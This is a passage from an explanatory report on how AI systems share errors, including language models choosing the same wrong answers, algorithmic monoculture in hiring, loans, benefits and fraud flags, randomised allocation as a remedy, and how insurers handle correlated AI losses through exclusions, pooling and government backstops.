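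For each pair of models on the leaderboards, the researchers took the questions that both models got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. Counting all questions would show little about shared mistakes, because two good models agree on most questions simply by being right. On the 71-model leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer on 60% of these questions, compared with 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On the larger leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

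Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. Accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. For the 71-model leaderboard, the researchers' regression estimates that two models of average accuracy from different companies agree about 60% of the time when both are wrong, rising to about 74% if each is one standard deviation more accurate than average. The résumé ratings showed the same tendency.

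Shared mistakes make one model less reliable as a check on another. When Kim and colleagues had models grade each other's answers, the graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a grader marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) found even closer agreement. They gave 15 models 305 questions with four options each. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among all 15 gave the right answer to 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% right. The models averaged about 75%, so if their errors had been independent, most of them would have been right on about 98% of the questions. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote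 can't show which model is right.

Some of the shared errors come from flaws in the test. All the models got the same five questions wrong. One of the five relied on a document the models hadn't seen, and another was ambiguous. Only one model correctly answered a further question, in which an answer option read "thirty percent (10%)". A faulty answer key would also make good models appear to share errors, since they would all give the same correct answer and be marked wrong.

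Forecasting questions avoid the problem of faulty answer keys because events determine the answers. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three models for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error on each question was the forecast minus the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

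The 0.77 correlation probably overstates how far the models share mistakes, because both models' errors are measured against the same outcome. If two forecasters answered 50% to every question, their errors would have a correlation of 1, though neither had made any particular mistake. Spiro contrasts the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but those come from other research. A fair comparison would need individual people's forecasts on the same questions.

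Much of this evidence is about old models. The newest models in the résumé test date from late 2024, and Spiro used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The Colombian test covers a wider range, from 2024 models such as Cohere's Command R to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but their makers have since replaced even those two. If accurate models do tend to make the same mistakes, today's models may share a larger part of their remaining mistakes, but none of these studies can confirm that.

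### Agreement is not the correlation of losses

These agreement rates should not be used as r in the variance formula. Suppose a second agency pays a housing benefit to the same 10,000 claimants, and each agency's system wrongly cuts off 1% of them. A decision to pay or not to pay has only one wrong answer, so the systems' agreement rate is 100% among claimants they both get wrong. The rate is the same whether they both wrongly cut off one claimant, the number expected if their errors were independent, or all 100.

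The claimant needs to know how much the two lists of victims overlap. The correlation between the two systems' errors is 0 if the lists share one name, about 0.5 if they share fifty, and 1 if they are identical.

Unlike this measure, the r that matters for an agency's budget measures whether an error on one file makes errors on other files more likely. An agency or its insurer has to worry about errors bunching together in this way, while a claimant has to worry about overlap, where both systems make errors on the same people. If both systems always wrongly cut off the same hundred people, the overlap is complete, but neither agency's number of errors changes. If a faulty update makes one system cut off a thousand people in a single month, that agency's errors bunch together, even if the other agency gets all thousand right.

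The formula applies to averaging several models' answers, as it did to the panels of AI judges. With Spiro's figure of 0.77, three forecasts would be equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

### People whom every system fails

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) use the term "outcome homogenisation" for particular people getting a bad result from every system they deal with. They measure it by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share you would expect if the systems failed people independently. If two systems each fail 1% of people, you would expect 0.01% of people to be failed by both. If the actual overlap is 0.5%, the ratio is 50.

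They expected systems with shared components to have higher ratios. To test this, they trained simple models to predict, for example, whether someone had a job or health insurance. The models learned either from the same people's records or from separate samples of the same population. Sharing records generally raised the ratio, though not in every test. It made almost no difference to accuracy, so an organisation that looked only at error rates would have seen nothing wrong. The ratios were also higher for individuals than for racial groups, so an organisation that compared groups could miss the problem too.

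The results for shared models were mixed. Bommasani and colleagues built several systems to label photographs of celebrities and found, contrary to their prediction, that the ratio was higher for systems trained from scratch than for those built on one large pre-trained model. With text, the ratio was highest for the systems that changed the shared model least, as they had predicted. They concluded that sharing is only part of the explanation.

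Errors in commercial products also overlap. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined commercial systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, with three systems for each task and eleven datasets in total. In every dataset, all three systems failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The table gives the ratio for four of the datasets.

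| Dataset | Error rates of the three systems | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, actual | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial emotions (RAFDB) | 28%, 34%, 39% | 3.8% | 15.2% | 4 |
| Spoken commands (DIGIT) | 22%, 26%, 47% | 2.7% | 12.9% | 5 |
| Sentiment of reviews (WAIMAI) | 11%, 15%, 18% | 0.3% | 6.5% | 22 |
| Spoken commands (AMNIST) | 1.5%, 1.5%, 4.3% | 0.001% | 0.2% | about 200 |

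The ratio is highest in the last row, where joint failures are rarest. The ratio is good for detecting that systems fail together, but someone deciding how much protection people need should look at the actual share of joint failures.

Improving one system did little for the cases that all of them failed. Those cases made up 27% of the errors a system could have corrected, but only 10% of its improvements. From 2020 to 2021, retraining reduced the mistakes that Amazon's system for judging reviews made on one dataset by about 300. The system corrected 78 cases that all three systems had got wrong, but it began to fail 78 others that the other two already got wrong, so the number of cases that all three failed did not fall.

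Replacing the systems with people might not help either. Toups and colleagues also compared two AI models with two dermatologists on 656 photographs of skin lesions, and the dermatologists' errors overlapped more than the models' did. The models' errors overlapped most for patients with the darkest skin. Both models failed on these patients 8.2 percentage points more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The overlap between the dermatologists' errors didn't vary significantly with skin colour.

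Some of this overlap occurs because certain cases are hard for everyone. In one set of photographs of faces, the systems failed together more often on pictures that human labellers disagreed about, but they also failed together on some that the labellers found easy. Difficulty alone would explain the commercial results only if about a quarter of the cases were some three and a half times as error-prone as the average. A wrongly rejected person loses the same amount whatever the cause of the overlap, but the cause affects the remedy. If her file lacks a crucial fact, a different system using the same file is likely to reject her too, whereas a hearing would let her supply the fact.

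### Two firms with one ranking

Shared errors can also harm the organisations that use the systems. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, imagine two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can use its own recruiter's ranking or buy an algorithm's ranking, which is more accurate but the same for every buyer. The firms hire in a random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

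The algorithm's drawback affects the firm that hires second. If both firms use the same ranking, the second firm has to take that ranking's second choice. With a separate ranking, it can usually hire that ranking's first choice, who is better on average if the two rankings are equally accurate.

Suppose three candidates would add $20,000, $10,000 and nothing to a firm's profits. A recruiter puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. (The figures below use the Mallows model, a standard model of imperfect rankings in which an order becomes less likely with each pair it gets the wrong way round.)

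| Rankings used | Expected gain per firm |
|---|---|
| Both firms use their own recruiters | $12,415 |
| One firm switches to the algorithm | $12,766 for that firm, $12,288 for the other |
| Both use the algorithm | $12,358 |

Each firm gains by switching to the algorithm, whatever the other does. So both switch, and each ends up $57 worse off than when both used recruiters. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen under fairly general conditions, no matter how accurate the recruiters are, provided the algorithm is only somewhat more accurate.

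The loss here is under half a per cent, and a much better algorithm would leave both firms ahead. The candidates' position also changes less than you might expect, because two of them get jobs whichever rankings the firms use. However, the best candidate misses out 12.7% of the time under the algorithm instead of 11.6%.

### Whether more people lose out

The philosopher Kathleen Creel, a co-author of both studies of overlap, thinks that shared systems wrong the people they shut out. She is mainly concerned with software that screens résumés before a person reads them. If every firm uses the same software, the applicants it rejects never reach a human reader at any firm. Creel's argument is contractualist, so it depends on whether those applicants could reasonably reject the arrangement. She thinks they could if there were an alternative that placed little burden on firms and reduced the number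 of people shut out everywhere, rather than just changing who they were. Her preferred alternative is for each firm to add some randomness to its screening.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that shared systems don't leave more people without jobs. (Raghavan also co-wrote the model of the two firms.) If there are 100 applicants and 90 jobs, ten people will be out of work whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety. Even when firms share a ranking, an applicant rejected by one can be hired by another, because once the first firm has hired the top candidate, the second-ranked candidate becomes the next firm's top choice.

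They illustrate this with three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms with one job each. Firm 1 hires first. Nobody knows anything about the algorithms, so every ranking is equally likely.

With a shared algorithm, there are six possible rankings. C is out of work only when ranked last, which happens in two of them (A-B-C and B-A-C), so C's chance of having no job is one in three.

With separate algorithms, there are 6 × 6 = 36 pairs of rankings, and C can miss out in two ways:

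- Firm 1 ranks A first, which happens in two rankings, and Firm 2 puts B above C, which happens in three. That makes six pairs.
- Firm 1 ranks B first and Firm 2 puts A above C, which makes another six.

C misses out in 12 of the 36 pairs, again one in three. By symmetry, the same is true of A and B.

C can end up without a job when the firms use separate algorithms, even if neither ranks C last. If Firm 1's order is A-C-B and Firm 2's is B-C-A, Firm 1 hires A and Firm 2 hires B, which leaves C without a job.

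Hedden and Raghavan consider several other forms of the objection:

- A shared algorithm might shut out a whole racial or other social group. They reply that this depends on the algorithms. If every available algorithm ranks some group at the bottom, sharing one is sure to exclude a group, and separate ones might not. If no algorithm is that biased, only separate ones could do it, through an unlucky combination of rankings.
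- Separate algorithms might give more people at least a chance of a job. But if the algorithms and the order of hiring are fixed, each person's outcome is just as settled as with a shared one.
- A shared algorithm might leave the same people out of work every year. Yet this can happen with separate ones even if they completely change their minds. If one firm's order is A-B-C and the other's is C-B-A, B misses out, and B misses out again if both firms reverse their rankings.

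They also reject Creel's focus on who reaches a human reader. In their view, an applicant whom the software screens out still had a chance, just as a sports team that misses the playoffs had a chance when the season began. They concede that getting an interview may be worth something in itself, but say that passing the screen is often of little use to someone who doesn't get the job.

The argument about numbers seems right for jobs. Its weakness is that it needs more than a fixed number of places, because each person must also be able to take only one. Kim and colleagues simulated both situations with their résumé ratings. In the first, every firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had chosen at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have had no interview anywhere. When the 20 firms used 20 different models, about 20% had none. The firms held the same number of interviews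 either way, but the models kept giving them to the same people. (Some of the résumés may have been a poor match for any of the jobs.)

In the other simulation, 30 firms each hired one of 60 applicants, so 30 people were always left without a job. Here a shared model had some advantages for applicants. Those who got jobs were more likely to get one they wanted, because the top candidates had several offers to choose from. Applying widely also mattered less, which helps people who don't have time to apply everywhere. Someone who sent 30 applications was about twice as likely to get a job as someone who sent one, compared with seven times when firms' preferences were random.

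The theory of bottlenecks suggests a complaint about which people lose and what they can do about it, and this complaint remains even when the number of losers is fixed. In *Algorithmic Pluralism*, Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023) imagine a society in which every good thing goes to warriors, and a single contest at age sixteen decides who becomes one. Making the contest fairer wouldn't help a talented scribe, or someone who would fight well but is bad at that particular contest. They want society to have several kinds of success and several ways of judging people.

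Hedden and Raghavan take another objection more seriously. If a shared system underrates someone, nobody tries her out, so nobody discovers the mistake. In their simulations, using separate systems revealed more about which options were best. A shared system that pooled all the separate systems' information did about as well, but Hedden and Raghavan doubt anyone could always build one in practice.

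### Loans, benefits and fraud flags

Hedden and Raghavan grant that the result changes if each firm hires everyone who scores above a fixed threshold. Separate algorithms then give each person more chances to pass, so fewer people are left without a job offer. They object that this scenario tacitly assumes extra jobs. But many of the decisions in which AI errors do the most harm have no fixed number of places.

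| Decision | Is the number of good outcomes fixed? | Can one person get several? | Do more people get nothing if systems share errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job offers | Roughly | Yes, but can accept only one | No |
| Interviews | Roughly | Yes | Yes |
| Loans | Partly | Yes, up to a limit | It depends on how much lenders can lend |
| Benefits owed by right | No | Yes | Yes |
| Clearing someone of fraud | No | Yes | Yes |

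Hedden and Raghavan treat lending like hiring, because creditors have limited money to lend and borrowers can take on only so much debt. Suppose 10,000 people who would repay apply to the same three banks, and each bank wrongly rejects 10% of them. If the banks share a system, 1,000 people get no loan. If their errors are independent, only about ten get none. That requires 990 more loans, so if the banks have money for only 9,000, they will have to raise their thresholds until 1,000 people get no loan.

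Lending probably resembles hiring during a credit squeeze, but it seems to work differently in ordinary times. A bank with a fixed threshold won't lower it just because other banks have turned down the same applicant, and a bank that finds more good borrowers can often raise more money to lend them. Competition may also help, since a lender can profit by spotting good borrowers that others miss. But a lender doesn't see whether the people it rejected would have repaid, so a shared mistake about them could last for years.

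Unlike an employer filling a job, an agency paying benefits that people have a right to doesn't have to turn one eligible claimant away to pay another. Here it matters how the errors overlap. If the two agencies' systems make independent errors, about 198 people lose one benefit and one person loses both. If the systems make identical errors, 100 people lose both. Both cases involve 200 wrongful decisions, but the identical errors harm about half as many people. They do more harm overall only if losing both benefits is more than twice as bad as losing one. That is probably true for a claimant who could have paid her rent with either benefit.

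Fraud flags are even less like hiring, because there is no limit on how many innocent people a bank can clear. Suppose a million people each have accounts at two banks, and each bank's system wrongly freezes the account of one customer in a thousand. If the errors are independent, about one person loses access to both accounts. The others affected lose one account for a while, which is a nuisance, but they can still buy food. If the banks use the same system and it makes the same mistakes at both, a thousand people lose access to both accounts.

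An investigation team that can look at only 500 cases a month is more like an employer, because taking one person off its list puts another on it. Even then, the limit doesn't protect anyone if the bank freezes accounts before an investigator looks at them.

### Drawing lots

Creel proposes randomness as a remedy for shared exclusion, and Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) work out how to use it in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*. They start from the philosopher John Broome's view that people can have a claim to a scarce resource. If one kidney patient has a 51% chance of surviving and another 49%, always choosing the first ignores the second patient's claim. A lottery weighted by the strength of each claim gives both a chance.

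The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that a weighted lottery could let someone with a very weak claim beat someone with a very strong one, such as a patient with a 1% chance of survival beating one with a 99% chance. Jain and colleagues therefore suggest giving some places to the people with the strongest claims and drawing lots only among those near the cutoff.

They tested this on Swiss data from 2003 about people looking for work. They imagined a job-search programme with room for a quarter of them, meant for those who would otherwise stay unemployed for at least a year. If the places were assigned at random, about 440 of every 1,000 would go to such people. If the places went to the people with the highest predicted risk, about 633 would. If half went to the highest-risk people and the rest were assigned by lottery among those on either side of the cutoff, about 625 would.

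The lottery lowers the success rate so little because the predictions weren't very accurate and barely distinguished between people near the cutoff. Choosing more carefully who enters the lottery lowers it even less. Jain and colleagues trained eleven versions of a model on random halves of the data. People whom all eleven versions selected got a place, and the others got a chance in proportion to the number of versions that selected them. For one type of model, this method decided 32% of the places by lot and lowered the success rate by only 0.2 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points for a lottery around the cutoff for the same number of places.

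Randomising helps when people face several such decisions. Suppose 100 people with equally good claims apply to three programmes with 50 places each. If all three use the same ranking, 50 people get into every programme and 50 get into none. If each programme instead fills its 50 places by a separate lottery, only about 12 or 13 people get into none. In simulations by Jain and colleagues with at least three decision-makers, giving up about 2% of expected results cut the share of people who got nothing anywhere by more than 20%.

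A lottery helps someone much less if she faces only one decision. She has a chance beforehand, but if she loses the draw she is no better off than if a ranking had rejected her. Hedden and Raghavan also question the moral argument. They don't find it obvious that fairness requires giving the weaker claimant any chance, and they note that Broome says only that the alternative is implausible.

Jain and colleagues would not use lotteries in criminal justice, because a court has to decide whether each defendant is guilty, not compare defendants. The same reasoning should rule out lotteries for fraud flags and for benefits that people have a right to. An agency that cut off eligible claimants by lot would spread its errors around, but everyone it cut off would still be entitled to the money. Lotteries suit things that are truly scarce, such as training places, where they seem worth the small drawback.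 The organisation would also have to let outsiders check the draw, for the same reason that a hotel's random checks need an audit.

### Training the systems separately

Where a lottery would be wrong, organisations can try to make their systems' errors less alike. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) study whether several lenders could do this with the same training data. Training usually involves random choices, so two runs on the same data can produce different systems. Suppose each run has a 20% chance of producing a system that wrongly rejects a particular borrower, and that the outcome depends only on those random choices. If three lenders train their systems separately, the chance that all three reject her is 0.2³, or 0.8%.

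Fresh runs don't help if the data causes the error. Suppose she belongs to a group that makes up one person in a thousand. A random sample of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of including nobody from that group, and all three systems may then reject her because none of them was trained on data from anyone like her. Every 2,300 or so additional records cut that chance tenfold, so with 7,000 records it is below 0.1%. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case no training method can avoid this problem, and that the lenders need more data.

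The lenders could collect those records at random, or they could look for people like her. A benefits agency that already knows its system does badly on irregular earnings can start a targeted search right away, adding more files from people with such earnings to its training data. If the second agency trains its system on the same files, with the same gap, that system will probably make the same mistake about a claimant who appeals.

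## Whether insurers can pool losses from AI errors

Organisations that can't stop their systems from making mistakes can still share the cost. A wholesaler with a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 million on each invoice has too few invoices for these errors to average out. But if 10,000 such firms, each with 10,000 invoices a year, buy cover from one insurer, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, give or take ten. Each firm then swaps a 1% chance of losing $1 million for a premium of about $10,000, plus a share of the insurer's expenses and profit.

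Pooling losses only works if the firms' errors are largely independent. If they all use the same AI model, a single fault could hit thousands of them in the same week. Insurers call this accumulation risk, the risk that one cause produces claims from many policyholders at once.

### Six conditions for insuring a risk

In 1982, Berliner listed the classical conditions for insuring a risk. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) condenses them to six and applies them to a range of AI failures. The table gives the paper's ratings for two events. In the first, one firm's AI system makes up a false statement that costs money. In the second, a model that many firms rely on fails for all of them at once.

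| Condition | One firm's system makes something up | A widely used model fails everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| The loss happens by chance | Yes | Yes |
| Insurers can estimate its probability and size | Yes | Partly |
| Losses are independent of one another | Yes | No |
| The largest possible loss has a limit | Yes | No |
| Buyers can afford a premium that covers the insurer's costs | Yes | No |
| Policyholders don't bring the loss about themselves | Yes | Yes |

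When a model that many firms use fails, the failure happens by chance and the firms have little control over it. Model companies publish reports on past outages, which give insurers some evidence about the risk. But all the firms have claims at once, the total grows with the number of users, and a premium that covered the worst case would cost more than firms would pay. Leung and colleagues consider the lack of independence and the unaffordable premium the decisive problems.

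The same mistake can affect one firm or many, depending on its cause. If a chatbot invents a refund policy because a firm wrote its instructions badly, only that firm is affected. But if an update to the underlying model causes the mistake, thousands of firms may have the same problem that day. An insurer that covers made-up statements therefore takes on some accumulation risk, the risk that one cause will produce many claims at once.

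Leung and colleagues are less confident that insurers can cover biased decisions, which only partly meet the conditions that losses be independent, possible to estimate and affordable to insure. That seems right for a benefits agency, where one flaw in an AI system can affect every claimant with irregular earnings.

### What a shared failure would cost

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, split an insurer's claims into two layers:

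**expected yearly claims = Nm + qNS**

Here N is the number of customers, m is each customer's expected ordinary claims for the year, q is the chance of a shared failure in any year, and S is the average claim per customer if that failure happens.

University researchers Xu and colleagues give an illustrative example with 100,000 customers and $100 million a year in ordinary claims, or $1,000 per customer. (Their table lists $10,000 per customer, which doesn't fit that total.) A shared failure has a 1% chance each year and would cost $50,000 per customer, which adds $50 million to the expected annual cost (1% × 100,000 × $50,000).

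The shared failure costs the insurer an average of $50 million a year, but it costs nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $5 billion in the other. An insurer that charged each customer $1,500 could put aside $50 million in a normal year, so it would need a century to save $5 billion. There is roughly a 10% chance that the failure happens in the first ten years, when the fund holds at most $500 million.

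Adding customers doesn't reduce the risk from the shared failure. Suppose the ordinary claims come from a 2% chance that a customer loses $50,000. With 100,000 independent customers, the average ordinary claim per customer has a standard deviation of only about $22. The shared failure adds a standard deviation of about $4,975, and would add the same with a million customers. In the variance formula, the correlation between customers' losses is about 0.34, so 100,000 customers spread the risk about as well as three independent ones would. Xu and colleagues also prove that if an insurer's funds can't cover the cost of the shared failure, its yearly chance of ruin is at least the chance of that failure, however large the insurer grows.

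The insurer could instead keep $5 billion of investors' money ready. If the investors want an extra 8% a year for putting it at risk, that costs $400 million a year, or $4,000 per customer. Because the losses aren't independent, the premium rises from $1,500 to $5,500 even though the expected claims haven't changed. Many customers would probably rather go without insurance at that price.

### How large the risk is now

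Kevin Kalinich of Aon, a large insurance broker, told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a very large AI loss at one company. But he said they couldn't easily price a model provider's mistake that caused "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk" for many companies (quoted in Leung and colleagues).

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) judge accumulation risk from AI to be "currently low or manageable through exclusions", because most uses of AI are still narrow and the market is young. Many developers also keep a second company's model ready in case the first fails, and providers tend to fix flaws quickly. However, Trout and colleagues expect the risk to change quickly, because three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) supply over 80% of the models that businesses build on, and firms are giving those models more important work.

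Both sides earn money from insurance. Aon arranges it, and Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI cover and maintains a safety standard for AI agents. His co-authors include Kalinich himself and employees of the insurers QBE and Generali, although they don't necessarily endorse every claim. The disagreement is therefore mostly about timing. Leung and colleagues declare no financial interest in the insurers they discuss.

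A backup model is more useful in an outage, which everyone can see, than when the first model keeps running but gives wrong answers that nobody notices. Different companies' models also often make the same mistakes, so a backup may not correct them. Policy exclusions make the risk manageable for insurers by leaving customers to bear the excluded losses.

### What insurers exclude

Until recently, most business policies didn't mention AI. A firm could claim for an AI error under its ordinary cover, and whether the insurer had to pay depended on wording written for other risks. Insurers call this silent cover. According to Trout and colleagues, it accounted for over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026, so insurers may be carrying a lot of accumulation risk they haven't priced.

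Since 1 January 2026, US insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies, which cover businesses against claims by other people. The Insurance Services Office, which writes model policy wording, provides these optional exclusions as forms CG 40 47, CG 40 48 and CG 35 08. The forms define generative AI as a system trained on data that can create content or responses. Trout and colleagues point out that this definition puts a simple chatbot in the same category as an agent that moves money. The definition also arguably leaves out a benefits agency's scoring model, which only produces a number.

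Some insurers have written exclusions of their own. W. R. Berkley has filed "absolute" exclusions, which are broader than the standard ones. One of them applies to the liability of directors and professionals. Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have also filed exclusions. Trout and colleagues report that US regulators have approved over 80% of such forms. Approval lets an insurer use a form but doesn't show how many policies contain it.

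Trade reports from late 2026 describe an unsettled market. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that insurers were divided and had no clear standard. In November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) said that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies and that most brokers' clients hadn't checked their cover. The article carries a tag for Testudo, which sells AI insurance. That month, Erin Kenneally said in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don’t Know They’ve Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) that insurers were removing AI cover from policies faster than they were adding it. Her company supplies evidence for pricing AI risks, so she, like Testudo, has something to gain from concern about gaps in cover.

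In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) expects disputes over the new exclusions for claims "arising out of" generative AI, a phrase that courts could read broadly. If a rival sues a firm over an advertisement that a chatbot drafted and an employee approved, it isn't obvious whether the claim arose out of AI or out of the employee's decision.

### What insurers cover

Insurers also sell policies that expressly cover AI errors. Munich Re has backed performance guarantees for AI systems since 2018. Armilla began selling AI liability insurance in April 2025 and now offers up to $25 million of cover, while AIUC offers up to $50 million. In March 2026 HSB, a Munich Re company, launched a policy for small businesses. Trout and colleagues say the largest users of AI will need limits ten or a hundred times higher than those now available.

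Leung and colleagues compared 26 insurance products and exclusions with 55 AI threats, using information up to May 2026. Insurers had taken a visible position on 461 of the 1,430 combinations. They claimed to cover 53% of the 461 and excluded 20%, and their wording on the rest was unclear. These figures come mostly from marketing material, so the share that insurers would pay for is probably lower. None of the products covered a failure shared across an insurer's customers.

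Cover also doesn't closely match what goes wrong. In a companion study of 3,054 public incidents, seven products covered the gradual decline of a model's accuracy, for which the researchers found no recorded incidents. Only three covered fraud with faked audio or video, the most common recent problem. (A gradual decline may simply attract less publicity than a fraud.)

A policy that covers AI errors may still exclude those that originate with the model provider. Trout and colleagues recommend this exclusion to control accumulation risk, and they list made-up statements as an example of a provider failure. They admit that without detailed logs it is often impossible to tell whether the model or the customer's own set-up caused an error. A firm that buys cover for made-up statements could therefore spend months disputing whether the exclusion applies.

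How a policy defines a single event can matter just as much. The wholesaler made about 1,070 errors of $100 each in the year of its faulty update. Suppose its insurance has a $2,000 deductible, the part of each loss that the policyholder pays. The insurer pays nothing if each error counts as a separate loss, but about $105,000 if the update counts as one event. After the September 11 attacks, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the two towers was one event or two. Trout and colleagues suggest that AI policies should specify what makes separate errors count as one event, such as a shared faulty dataset.

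### Insurers as overseers

An insurer that pays for errors has a reason to prevent them. Suppose an AI agent pays a firm's bills and sends one payment in 1,000 to the wrong account, losing the whole amount. The expected loss on a $50,000 payment is then $50. If a $20 check by an employee catches 80% of these errors, it saves $40 in expected claims, and the insurer can offer a premium discount that makes the check worthwhile for the firm. On a $1,000 payment, the same check saves 80 cents, so a sensible insurer wouldn't ask for it.

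Xu and colleagues tested a rule of this kind on 1,000 records of AI agents doing coding work. The rule triggered a check only when the expected saving in claims exceeded the cost of checking. It intervened in 19% of tasks and reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. A panel of AI reviewers did equally well but intervened in 51% of tasks. The agents' actions were real, but the researchers calculated the dollar losses using their own rules, so the result is better evidence for targeted checking than for the exact savings. More accurate premiums alone did not reduce losses, because they only changed who paid.

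Deductibles also give firms a reason to be careful, since firms still pay part of each loss. Deductibles suit the wholesaler's ordinary $100 errors because these already average out within the firm, and insuring them would only add paperwork.

Insurers can also demand audits. AIUC ties its cover to an audit against its own standard, which requires new performance tests every quarter. AIUC has a reason to make the standard demanding, because it pays when certified systems fail, but it also makes money by certifying them. A start-up called Harbor plans to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad decisions before they take effect and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading. Harbor just raised $10 million* (2026).

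American anaesthesia offers one encouraging precedent. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, anaesthesiologists and insurers pooled data on claims to find safer practices, and insurers cut premiums by 15–25% for doctors who adopted them. Anaesthesia deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Trout and colleagues consider the project a major cause, though medicine was improving in other ways too.

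The record of cyber insurance is more mixed. In a survey of German businesses, losses from cyberattacks rose over four years by about 70% among insured firms and by 250% across the economy, but insurers may simply have chosen safer customers. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that many scholars doubt whether cyber insurance improves security. When insurers compete hard for business, they tend to relax their requirements, so an AI insurer may stop asking for human review if its rivals don't ask for it.

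### When the harmed person has no policy

An insurer has a financial reason to prevent only the losses it pays for. Liability insurance covers what a firm legally owes to other people, so someone the firm has harmed usually has to make a claim and show that the firm is liable before the insurer pays. She may never learn that an AI system made the mistake, she may be unable to get the records that would prove it, or her loss may be too small to interest a lawyer.

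Suppose a benefits agency buys liability insurance, and its system wrongly cuts off 100 claimants a year, causing each an average of $10,000 in harm. The total harm is $1 million, but if only five claimants can prove their case, the insurer pays $50,000. Extra checks costing $200,000 a year would prevent 80 of the errors and $800,000 of harm but save the insurer only about $40,000, so it has no financial reason to ask for them. An insurer that oversees payments to the wrong account well can therefore still oversee wrongful benefit decisions poorly.

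Insurers may prefer that errors stay hidden. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that some insurers have helped policyholders hide damaging information to protect them from lawsuits. They want governments to require reports of serious AI incidents, which would help both the people harmed and insurers trying to set prices.

Other policies cover the policyholder's own losses. The fund in which each claimant paid $10 would be cover of this kind, and its members wouldn't have to prove that the agency was careless. The agency could also promise a fixed payment to anyone whose benefits it wrongly stopped, and insure that promise. Munich Re already backs AI companies' guarantees to customers about how well a product will perform. Under a promise to claimants, the agency or its insurer would pay for every discovered error, but not for undiscovered ones.

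### Public backstops

Leung and colleagues consider several ways to deal with a shared failure that private insurers can't cover alone. Firms can keep a working alternative to their main model, and some already do. Groups of similar firms can form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, and buy extra cover for the worst losses. Investors could also buy catastrophe bonds, which pay interest but lose their value if a specified disaster happens. The disaster is hard to specify, because an outage of a certain length might cause huge insured losses or hardly any.

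The remaining option for the largest losses is a government backstop. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer some cover for AI disasters costing up to about $50 billion, but almost none beyond that. Their main precedent is the US Price-Anderson Act, which covers nuclear accidents in three layers. Insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively pays about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for the rest.

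A government can cover a rare disaster more cheaply than an insurer because it can borrow or raise taxes afterwards instead of keeping billions of dollars ready. In the example with 100,000 customers, if the government covered losses above the first $500 million of a shared failure and charged customers the expected cost of doing so, the insurer would need a tenth as much capital.

| Part of each customer's yearly premium | Insurer covers everything | Government covers losses above $500 million |
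|---|---|---|
| Ordinary claims | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Insurer's expected cost of a shared failure | $500 | $50 |
| Return to investors | $4,000 | $400 |
| Charge for the government's cover | None | $450 |
| Total | $5,500 | $1,900 |

If the government charged nothing, taxpayers would subsidize these customers by $45 million a year. The firms would also have less reason to avoid depending on one model. Leung and colleagues think a backstop would create more of this moral hazard (carelessness encouraged by protection) than any of the alternatives. They would counter it by leaving firms and insurers with part of each loss. They also think a backstop would be politically difficult, since no AI disaster has yet forced governments to act.

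Trout and colleagues reply that governments already provide a backstop without charging for it, because they can't credibly promise to let essential industries collapse. After the September 11 attacks, insurers withdrew cover for terrorism, which grounded aircraft and halted construction until the government stepped in. A government that arranged the cover in advance could at least set a price and demand safety measures. This argument is persuasive for a failure that could stop thousands of firms from operating, provided the price reflects how heavily each firm depends on the model they share.

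A backstop that pays only valid liability claims would still leave out people who can't prove theirs. Trout and colleagues discuss strict liability for some AI catastrophes, under which victims wouldn't need to show that anyone had been careless. But a claimant who loses her flat because of one wrong decision hasn't suffered what insurers call a catastrophe, so she would still have to prove her case in the ordinary way.

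## Whether the harm was undone in five deployments

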